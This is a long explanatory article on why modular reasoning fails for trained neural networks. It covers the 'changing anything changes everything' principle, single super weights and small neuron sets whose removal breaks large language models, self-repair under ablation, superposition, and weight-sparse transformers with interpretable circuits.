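# Small changes with wide effects in neural networks, and the limits of reasoning about them part by part

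## Modular reasoning and why trained networks resist it

Modular reasoning means drawing conclusions about a whole system from separate knowledge of its parts. It depends on each part having an interface, which is a statement of what goes in, what comes out and what the rest of the system may rely on. People use it when a system is too large for one person to hold in mind. A mechanic replaces an alternator without testing the brakes again, and a programmer rewrites the inside of a sorting routine without rereading the code that calls it. Both assume that changing one part leaves the others as they were, which is usually safe because somebody designed the system that way.

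A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted using examples. Nobody assigns jobs to the individual numbers or writes interfaces between groups of them. Modular reasoning often misleads engineers who work on neural networks, because a small change can alter seemingly unrelated behaviour. Many other changes do almost nothing, which makes the harmful ones harder to anticipate.

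### What engineers gain from modules

The classic account of modularity, Parnas's (1972) *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, is about ordinary software. It lists the benefits that programmers expected from modules: separate groups could write them with little communication, someone could change one drastically without changing the others, and people could study the system one module at a time. Parnas then showed that these benefits depend on where the program is divided.

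Parnas's example is a small indexing program. It takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line (by repeatedly moving the first word to the end) and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. He divided it into modules in two ways. In the conventional design, each processing step is a module, and all the modules work directly on the text in memory, where characters are packed four to a machine word. In the alternative, a single module holds the text, and the others call its functions, one of which returns a given character of a given word of a given line. Changing the packing would require rewriting every module in the conventional design but only the storage module in the alternative, because no other module there depends on how the text is stored.

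A good interface therefore lets an engineer check the storage module alone, by calling its functions and comparing the answers with the description. If a new version passes the same checks, the engineer can install it without re-examining everything else. Some engineers make the terms explicit in an assume-guarantee contract, under which a component delivers a given property provided its surroundings meet a given assumption. Changing the inside of a module is safe only to the extent that the interface covers what other parts depend on, and interfaces are hard to write well even by hand. Parnas admitted that he had made a mistake in his own by promising callers a particular order of rotations they did not need, which ruled out some good ways of building the module.

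Parnas also said that the two designs could conceivably produce identical running programs. They would then differ only in the descriptions people use to understand or change the program. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find modules in a neural network, because training produces only the running program, without such descriptions.

### How a network computes

A network applies functions, called layers, one after another. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes this as f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input and each function turns one list of numbers into another. A typical layer computes each output number by taking a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and then applying a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The multipliers in those sums are the weights, also called parameters. The numbers the network computes along the way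 for a particular input are its activations. Activations differ between inputs, but a trained network uses the same weights for every input, so changing one weight can affect the output for any input whose computation uses that weight.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nearly all of them use the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for the purpose. For each token a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. If x₀ is the starting code and g₁, g₂ and g₃ stand for what the first three layers compute, the stream after three layers is

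x₃ = x₀ + g₁(x₀) + g₂(x₁) + g₃(x₂).

A change to g₁ thus alters the input of every later layer, since whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless another layer cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting links between layers as "virtual weights". The product of an early layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights gives the extent to which the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them.

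The same arithmetic also lets components stay separate. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while an attention head (a unit that carries information from one token's stream to another's) often works in only 64 or 128 of them. Two heads can write to entirely different parts of the stream and never interact. But Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a layer that processes each token separately typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results. The researchers concluded that the signals must share dimensions and overlap, which is called superposition. This resembles Parnas's conventional design, in which every module worked on a common store and depended on its format,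 except that no document records the stream's format.

Training sets the weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. For each weight, the training procedure calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in that weight if all the others stayed fixed. It then adjusts all the weights at once, each slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process a great many times. The examples constrain only the final output. As *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, puts it, the training data "does not say what each individual layer should do", so any division of labour within the network is acceptable if it lowers the loss.

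Each layer also has to adjust to neighbouring layers that are changing. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), quoted in Fleuret's *Deep learning* (2020), observed that the distribution of a layer's inputs keeps changing during training as the weights of the layers before it change. The final weights suit one another, and there is no particular reason for them to suit different neighbouring layers.

A language model first goes through pretraining, on a very large body of text. Developers then usually continue with fine-tuning, which is further training of the already trained model on a smaller set of examples, to make it follow instructions or take on a specialised job. A common overall measure of such a model is its perplexity on a test text of N tokens:

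perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well as if it had spread its bets evenly over ten tokens at every step. Lower is better, and a rise of several orders of magnitude means that the output has broken down. Because perplexity is an average over a whole text, it can stay nearly still while a rare behaviour changes completely.

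### The CACE principle

This kind of coupling is usually called the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The name comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), a paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google on the long-term maintenance of machine-learning systems. They give the example of a model with input features x₁ to xₙ. If the distribution of values in x₁ shifts, the weights or importance of all the other features may change, whether engineers retrain the model from scratch or let it adapt as data arrives. Adding or removing a feature can do the same. They extend the principle to learning settings, sampling methods, data selection and nearly any other adjustment.

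Sculley and colleagues drew on long experience with live systems but reported no experiments, so the principle is best taken as a well-informed warning. Their detailed explanation is also milder than the slogan, because they write only that the other weights "may" change.

Sculley and colleagues describe a pattern called the correction cascade, which can arise when engineers connect several models. A team has a model for problem A and needs one for a slightly different problem A′, so it trains a small second model to correct the first model's output. This is quick, and somebody may later stack a third model on the second. Each correction fits the particular errors of the model beneath it. Eventually the system can reach what they call an improvement deadlock, where making any single component more accurate makes the whole system less accurate.

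With undeclared consumers, the dependence is also invisible. A model writes its predictions to a log or a shared file, and another team starts using them as an input without telling anyone. The model's owners then cannot know what their next update will affect. Even a correction can cause errors downstream if a signal has always run too high, a consuming model has been trained on the inflated values, and the owners fix the signal without announcing it. Compilers and linkers can list the dependencies in ordinary code, but Sculley and colleagues found such tools far less common for data dependencies.

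They offered a remedy for each problem, and each has a price:

- Against entanglement, engineers can train separate models and combine their answers. This suits problems that split naturally into sub-problems. Elsewhere, combinations often work because the models make unrelated errors, and an improved member whose remaining errors resemble the others' can make the combination worse.
- Engineers can also watch for changes in predictions as they occur, with measurements broken down by slices of the data. Nothing here prevents the spread of a change; it only comes to light sooner.
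- Against correction cascades, a team can give the original model extra features that distinguish the cases, so that it learns the corrections itself, or pay for a separate model for A′.
- Against undeclared consumers, owners can restrict access or require formal service agreements.
- Where an input signal keeps changing, its users can keep a frozen copy until somebody has vetted the new version. The copy goes stale, and several versions need upkeep.

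Most of these measures put boundaries around models and leave the inside of each model as entangled as before. The same is true of a recent proposal for large language models. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) restated CACE for systems in which training optimises representations, intermediate computations and the choice of output together against one global loss. They propose dividing such systems with "symbolic seams", which are checkpoints between learned components where the data has a declared format and explicit, versioned rules apply. Replacing a component would then require new checks only at the seams next to it. They acknowledge that a seam makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee that all downstream reasoning is correct.

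### A worked example with two sensors

The smallest system that shows the effect has two weights. Let X be an unknown quantity that varies around zero with variance 1. Two sensors measure it, each adding its own independent noise, with variances s₁ and s₂. The estimate of X is w₁ times the first reading plus w₂ times the second, and training by least squares picks the weights that minimise the mean squared error:

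error = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁²s₁ + w₂²s₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives w₁ = (1 − w₂)/(1 + s₁) and w₂ = (1 − w₁)/(1 + s₂). When both noise variances are 1, both weights are 1/3. Retraining with the first sensor's noise variance raised to 3 changes the weights to 1/7 and 3/7. Retraining without the first sensor gives the second a weight of 1/2.

| Situation | w₁ | w₂ | Mean squared error |
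|---|---|---|---|
| Both noise variances 1, trained | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First noise variance 3, old weights kept | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| First noise variance 3, retrained | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| First weight set to zero by hand | 0 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| First sensor removed, retrained | none | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second sensor's hardware and noise are the same in all of these cases, yet its proper weight is 1/3, 3/7 or 1/2 depending on its neighbour. This is because the formula for w₂ contains w₁. An engineer who examined the second sensor alone could not work out what weight it should have.

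The coupling arises because both readings contain X. If the two inputs to a linear model like this were uncorrelated, least squares would set each weight independently of the other, so the remark by Sculley and colleagues that no inputs are ever really independent is too strong as a general statement. Coupling alone also does not make a system unpredictable. We can calculate by hand exactly how these two weights will respond, but there is no such formula for a large network with billions of weights.

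### Four kinds of change

CACE covers several different events under one slogan, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

*Changing the input to a frozen model* leaves its weights unchanged. In the example, the first sensor gets noisier while the weights stay at 1/3, and the error rises from 1/3 to 5/9, which is more than it would be after discarding the sensor and retraining. Rewording the prompt to a finished language model is a change of this kind.

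Someone can change a weight directly by editing or deleting it and leaving the others alone. Setting w₁ to zero by hand gives an error of 5/9, because w₂ still has the value that suited the old w₁. Retraining would have reduced the error to 1/2.

*Further training*, such as fine-tuning, can change all the weights, even those with no obvious link to the new examples. It can repair damage, as it does in the table, but it can also disturb things that worked.

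When one model in a chain is replaced, the owners of the models that use its output may or may not retrain them. Retraining is not always enough. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a system of the sort that a self-driving car might use. A first model estimates disparity, the offset between the left and right images of a stereo camera, and a fixed formula converts disparity to distance. Separate detectors then use the resulting 3D points to find cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues swapped in a disparity model trained with a different loss. It did better on the chosen test, with an average error of 1.21 against 1.28, but most of the detection scores fell even after the detectors were retrained on its output.

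For cars, average precision in 3D (higher is better) fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one type of detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another. For pedestrians, it fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the first type but barely changed with the second, going from 43.02 to 43.10. The damage therefore depended heavily on which detector used the disparity model's output. Car detection probably got worse because the new disparity model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond 40, and most cars are relatively far away. The drop in pedestrian detection is harder to explain, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy points from distant pedestrians were interfering with the detector's training. When they left those pedestrians out of the training set, the new disparity model improved detection, scoring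 34.20 against the old model's 30.53 with the first type of detector.

Wu and colleagues also constructed a toy case in which two upstream models make errors that cancel, so perfecting one of them makes the downstream model perform worse. They noted that improving an upstream model often helps the models downstream too, but it is not guaranteed to.

How much a change matters is a separate question from what kind of change it is. Almost any retraining slightly shifts every output of a network, often harmlessly. That literally satisfies "changing anything changes everything", but it doesn't establish the much stronger claim that some important behaviour has changed far from the place of the edit. Small shifts can still matter where a decision depends on a cut-off. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the two-sensor estimate exceeds 1, and both sensors read 1.6. The original weights give about 1.07,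 so the alarm sounds. The weights retrained for the noisier sensor give about 0.91, so it stays silent. Sculley and colleagues warned about this case in particular, since engineers often set such thresholds by hand and a model update can make them invalid. But the alarm changes only for readings near the threshold, where an engineer would know to look. A different problem arises when a model gets worse at a task nobody thought was related to the update, and an average such as perplexity may not reveal it.

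The effects of a change are harder to check without a specification, an exact statement of what the system must do. Without one, a tester has no list of behaviours that should stay fixed and no agreed way to tell a regression (something the system used to get right and now gets wrong) from an acceptable difference. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, found that learned models lack both a requirements specification and a design specification. This gap is hard to close because, as Sculley and colleagues observed, engineers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot write the desired behaviour as program logic.

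## Llama-7B: removing one weight out of seven billion

Llama-7B is a language model from Meta with about seven billion weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set only one of those weights to zero, and the model then produced gibberish. This is the same kind of change as setting w₁ to zero by hand in the two-sensor example, except that w₁ was one of only two weights. Setting almost any other single weight in Llama-7B to zero would have made no visible difference.

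Yu and colleagues, working at Apple, measured the damage with seven standard tests of language understanding, common sense and school science, and with perplexity on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) and web pages (C4). For comparison, they kept the critical weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the critical one.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy (%) | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
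|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.11 | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22 | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| The one critical weight zeroed | 35.14 | 1,211 | 764 |
| Critical weight zeroed, its activation restored | 50.09 | 721 | 476 |

The broken model's average of 35 overstates its ability, because six of the seven tests are multiple-choice and random guessing would average about 29. On the seventh, LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and its score fell from 73.51 to 0.52.

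Yu and colleagues called such a weight a super weight. They listed models from several developers and found between one and six super weights in each.

### How one weight reaches every later layer

The critical weight is in the third of Llama-7B's layers, in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The block computes

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

where h is a rescaled copy of the token's residual stream. The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn h into a longer list of numbers. SiLU is a smooth relative of the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The down-projection matrix, W_down, then shrinks the result to the width of the stream.

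If x is the long list that enters the down-projection, each output is a sum of thousands of products, yⱼ = Σ Wⱼₖxₖ. Usually no single product matters much. But entry 7003 of x is unusually large, and so is the weight that connects it to output 3968. Their product swamps the rest of the sum:

y₃₉₆₈ ≈ W₃₉₆₈,₇₀₀₃ × x₇₀₀₃.

The result is one enormous activation, which Yu and colleagues named the super activation. Zeroing the weight shrinks it by 75%.

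The block's output is then added to the residual stream, which carries it past later layers through skip connections. Those layers add very little at that position, so the huge number stays there. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied the same phenomenon in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models. It found that the middle layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the huge activation at that position, and that a few layers near the end cancel the activation by adding a similar number with the opposite sign.

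The huge activation appears on only a few tokens, nearly always the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a full stop. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so the early attention heads process it the same way whatever text follows. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produce the spike when they come first. Each later block rescales its input to a standard size, and when one or a few values are so large, this shrinks the rest to nearly zero. The block therefore works with almost the same numbers whichever token it was. Sun and colleagues concluded that these activations work as "implicit parameters", constants that the rest of the network has learned to use. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token when they have little to fetch from elsewhere. Deleting the super weight changes a constant that dozens of later layers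 depend on, and no interface records that dependence.

Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight makes very common words and punctuation more probable in the model's output. Averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

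### What the huge activation leaves unexplained

Restoring the super activation only partly repairs the model, so the super weight seems to matter for more than creating that activation. Yu and colleagues left the weight at zero and wrote the activation's original value into the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35 to about 50, which they calculate as recovering 42% of the loss, but WikiText-2 perplexity was still above 700.

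More than half of the damage therefore comes from something other than the lost spike. The weight is used in the computation for every token, not only the ones with the spike, so removing it may also cause many smaller errors that add up. The 42% figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores (HellaSwag and Winogrande) look like copying errors. They equal the intact model's scores to the second decimal, while the other five remain far below. On those five tests, the recovery is about 31%.

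A small experiment on another model suggests that the weight is critical only because the others were trained around it. *Superweight Surgery*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes zeroing one published super weight in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884. The experimenter then froze the whole model except for a trainable correction to one row of the damaged matrix. After 400 training steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2. The correction was spread over tens of entries in the row rather than simply restoring the missing weight, and keeping only the 16 largest entries made the repair much worse. This is one person's result on one model, but it agrees with the two-sensor example, where retraining partly reversed the damage from deletion.

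A network can work well without such large activations. Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-weight models from scratch with different designs. Adding a rescaling step at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Another variant cut the largest activation to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. The comparison covered activations, attention and perplexity, so it doesn't show whether removing a single weight could still break these models.

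### Why size is a poor guide

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion on ten models. For five of them they used coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and it became too large to compute in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests did not always fall as sharply. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

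They had no coordinates for the other five models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections, which had no measurable effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest weights had a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, and zeroing them left perplexity at 12.21.

This result is too weak to support Subramanian and colleagues' claim that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs". Deleting 7,000 very large weights had also done little to Llama-7B, which certainly has a super weight. A large weight has a large effect only if its input is also large, and that can't be inferred from the weight's size. The null result would therefore be expected whether or not the five models have super weights elsewhere.

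There is also direct evidence that at least some of the five models contain the same mechanism. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the huge activations in six models to a single entry in the input of one early feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five "no effect" models, that entry was about 8.8 on the first token of a sample text, while every other entry was below 2. When that entry is large, a single column of the down-projection dominates the block's output. Mao and colleagues found a similar arrangement with three columns in Qwen2.5-1.5B and with two in Llama 2 7B. One of the two columns in Llama 2 7B contains the super weight that Yu and colleagues had located by a different method. Mao and colleagues did not show that deleting one weight would break Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen2.5-1.5B, and there is some reason to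 doubt that it would.

### Three neurons in a 72-billion-weight model

The doubt comes from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), in which Qin, Yu and colleagues masked neurons instead of weights. Masking a neuron means forcing its activation to zero, which removes the effect of every weight that feeds it. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and then masked them from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

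Removing three neurons from Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10.23 to about 22,400 and reduced its score to zero on all seven of the further tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The number of neurons needed ranged from three to 45 across the 21 models, and the severity of the damage also varied widely. Gemma-7B's perplexity rose by more than 20 orders of magnitude, while removing 45 neurons from Qwen2.5-32B raised its perplexity only from 7.40 to 101. Most of the critical neurons were in down-projections, which is consistent with the findings of Yu and colleagues.

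Qin and colleagues found critical sets in Qwen2.5-1.5B and in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, so these models too have a weak point that choosing by size had missed. But the weak point was a group. For the 1B model they masked every combination of its four critical neurons:

| Neurons masked in Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
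| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

If the four effects on the logarithm of perplexity added up, masking all four neurons would give a perplexity of about 19.6. An engineer who tested the neurons one at a time would have judged each one harmless to mask, and would have been wrong about the set by a factor of about 80,000. Modular reasoning fails here because true statements about each neuron lead to a false conclusion about all four together.

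### How uneven the sensitivity is

Most individual weights matter very little. When Yu and colleagues deleted 7,000 of the model's largest weights, its perplexity barely changed. Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), whom Subramanian and colleagues cite, found that engineers can remove 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights, starting with the smallest, without retraining it. But Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* that changing at most 0.5 weights per million can severely degrade a model. In a model the size of Llama-7B, that would be no more than 3,500 weights.

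Not every ability depends on just a few weights. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) describes a test on the weights that a small Llama model uses specifically for mathematics. When random portions of that set were removed, performance fell roughly linearly with the number of weights removed, and it mattered little which portion was chosen. An engineer could therefore estimate the damage from the number of weights removed, which is not possible with a super weight.

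The CACE principle therefore does not describe these networks well if it means that every change is dangerous. Nearly all single deletions are safe, so someone could delete thousands of weights at random, see no harm and wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

### Finding the critical weights in advance

Testing seven billion deletions one by one is impractical, so Yu and colleagues use activations to narrow the search. They run the model once, on a single prompt, and record the largest input and output values of each down-projection. When both spike in the same layer, their positions give the column and row of a candidate weight. They set that weight to zero, run the model again and repeat until the largest activations are mostly gone.

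This does restore some ability to predict. The search takes almost no compute, and Subramanian and colleagues reproduced five collapses using coordinates that others had already published. Yu and colleagues found that the coordinates stayed the same in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B they checked, so one search can cover more than one version of a model. Engineers can also use the result when they compress a model by rounding its numbers to 8 bits. Keeping the one huge activation at higher precision gives 71–83% of the benefit of SmoothQuant, an established method that rescales every channel.

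A spike only identifies a candidate weight, though, and that weight may not be critical. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) reports that some spikes appeared with Apple's demonstration prompt but disappeared in an average over 100 varied prompts. Several of the models in that test, which route each token through a few of many "expert" sub-networks, still wrote coherently after losing their candidate weights.

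The search can also miss important parameters, because it looks only for single weights in down-projections. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) describes one in Llama 2 13B, among the multipliers that rescale a layer's input. Resetting it to its initial value raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224. The search could also miss a group like the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, since removing any one of them does little harm. Other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one, which makes single deletions harder to interpret.

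The search for activation spikes finds damage that is hard to miss, because the model stops making sense. It does not detect smaller losses, which can be just as uneven. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the 7,000 other weights in Llama-7B, average accuracy fell by less than one point, but more than half of the total loss came from a single test, LAMBADA, where the score dropped from 73.51 to 69.88.

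## Explaining a network part by part: backup attention heads and weight-sparse transformers

Researchers also use ablation to learn what a component of a network does. They remove or overwrite the component, run the model again and attribute any loss of performance to its absence. If performance doesn't change, they may conclude that the component is irrelevant to the task. Both inferences assume that the other components contribute what they did before, but in language models their contributions often change after an ablation.

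The replacement value also matters. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which preserves any constant that later layers rely on. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues sentences that break off just before a name. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the right name's logit was than the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56,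 and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit (a subset of components that performs a task) of 26 heads. Some of the heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Removing all three name movers shrank the gap by only 5%, although losing the heads that write the answer ought to have ruined the model's performance.

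Eight other heads now supplied the name. Before the ablation, four of these backup heads had behaved much like name movers, while the others had done different things, such as copying both names equally. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with its own prompts. Removing the name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs as well reduced the gap by a further 0.57, so the backups were making up for the loss. Removing both groups entirely did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

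Ablating either group alone therefore makes it seem less important than it is. The backups compensate when the name movers are removed, and removing the backups has little effect while the name movers still work.

### How much of the damage later layers undo

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-weight Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and resample-ablated its layers one at a time. For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from another attention layer contributing more. The rest came from late feed-forward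 blocks that normally suppress the model's top prediction but suppressed it less once it had weakened.

These studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Models of several sizes and families showed some self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

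They attributed perhaps 30% of the effect to the rescaling step before the output. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything left, including the other components' support for the right answer.

### Compensation without a repair mechanism

An ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so later components must be applying the same functions to different inputs, rather than detecting damage and responding to it as the term "self-repair" suggests. Suppose an early head adds 5 to the right answer's score and a later head subtracts 60% of whatever the early head adds, for a net effect of 2. Removing the early head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5, and an observer could mistake this for a 60% repair.

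Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works this way. They asked four chat models to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers varied their signal, λ, from its normal value (1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). They then measured how much each later component supported the right verdict and fitted a straight line:

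support = a + γλ.

A negative γ means that the component's support rises as the original signal weakens. Lines fitted at three settings of λ predicted the support at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead give a flat line followed by a jump. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them with a negative γ. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task also followed the rule, all with a negative γ.

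The main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose components whose weights already linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ for other tasks and components. Gong and colleagues' results support the view that backup heads take over gradually, since these heads contributed more as the team removed more of the name movers.

Layers also counteract one another when no part of the network has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated and −1 exactly opposite. GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show this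 pattern, so the two phenomena must be at least partly separate.

An ablation therefore measures a component together with everything that responds to it. Gong and colleagues use this to find hidden backups. They measure each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. On the name task, a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the user must already know which main heads to remove. On other mechanisms, the scores correlated only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

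### Three features in two dimensions

Even with perfect ablations, researchers would still have to choose what to ablate. Heads and neurons are convenient units, but a network may store a feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") as a direction across many neurons. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular.

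The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Place their directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

The network stores the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. These values are correct, so three features fit in two dimensions as long as they occur one at a time. If features 1 and 2 occur together, the network reads each as 0.5 instead of 1.

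Now suppose further training turns feature 1's direction towards feature 2's and updates the component that reads feature 1 to match. Nothing about features 2 and 3 changes.

| Features present | Readings at first (1, 2, 3) | Feature 1 turned by 30° | Feature 1 turned by 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.13, 0, 0.13 | 0, 0, 0 |

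After the 30° turn, a test of single features would find nothing wrong, and features 1 and 2 even read better as a pair. But features 1 and 3 nearly cancel when they occur together. After 60° they cancel completely, and feature 1 alone produces a false reading of feature 2. In two dimensions, moving feature 1 away from one neighbour brings it closer to the other. Large networks have thousands of dimensions, so any one pair of features can interfere much less, but there are far more pairs.

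Researchers still disagree about how far superposition makes individual neurons useless as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for expressing activations as combinations of a few learned features.

### Training a network with few connections

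Researchers can train a network in a way that makes it less likely to become tangled, instead of untangling it afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept across many places.

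To test whether the parts separated, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched automatically for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else in the network frozen at its average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

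The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early feed-forward block computes two numbers, one showing that a token is an opening quotation mark and the other showing which kind. A later attention head uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that number determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so a person could check all of them.

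Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed, which did not happen when GPT-2's name movers were removed. These sparse models therefore seem to have no large reserve of backups for such tasks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found explanations that held up under testing for a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

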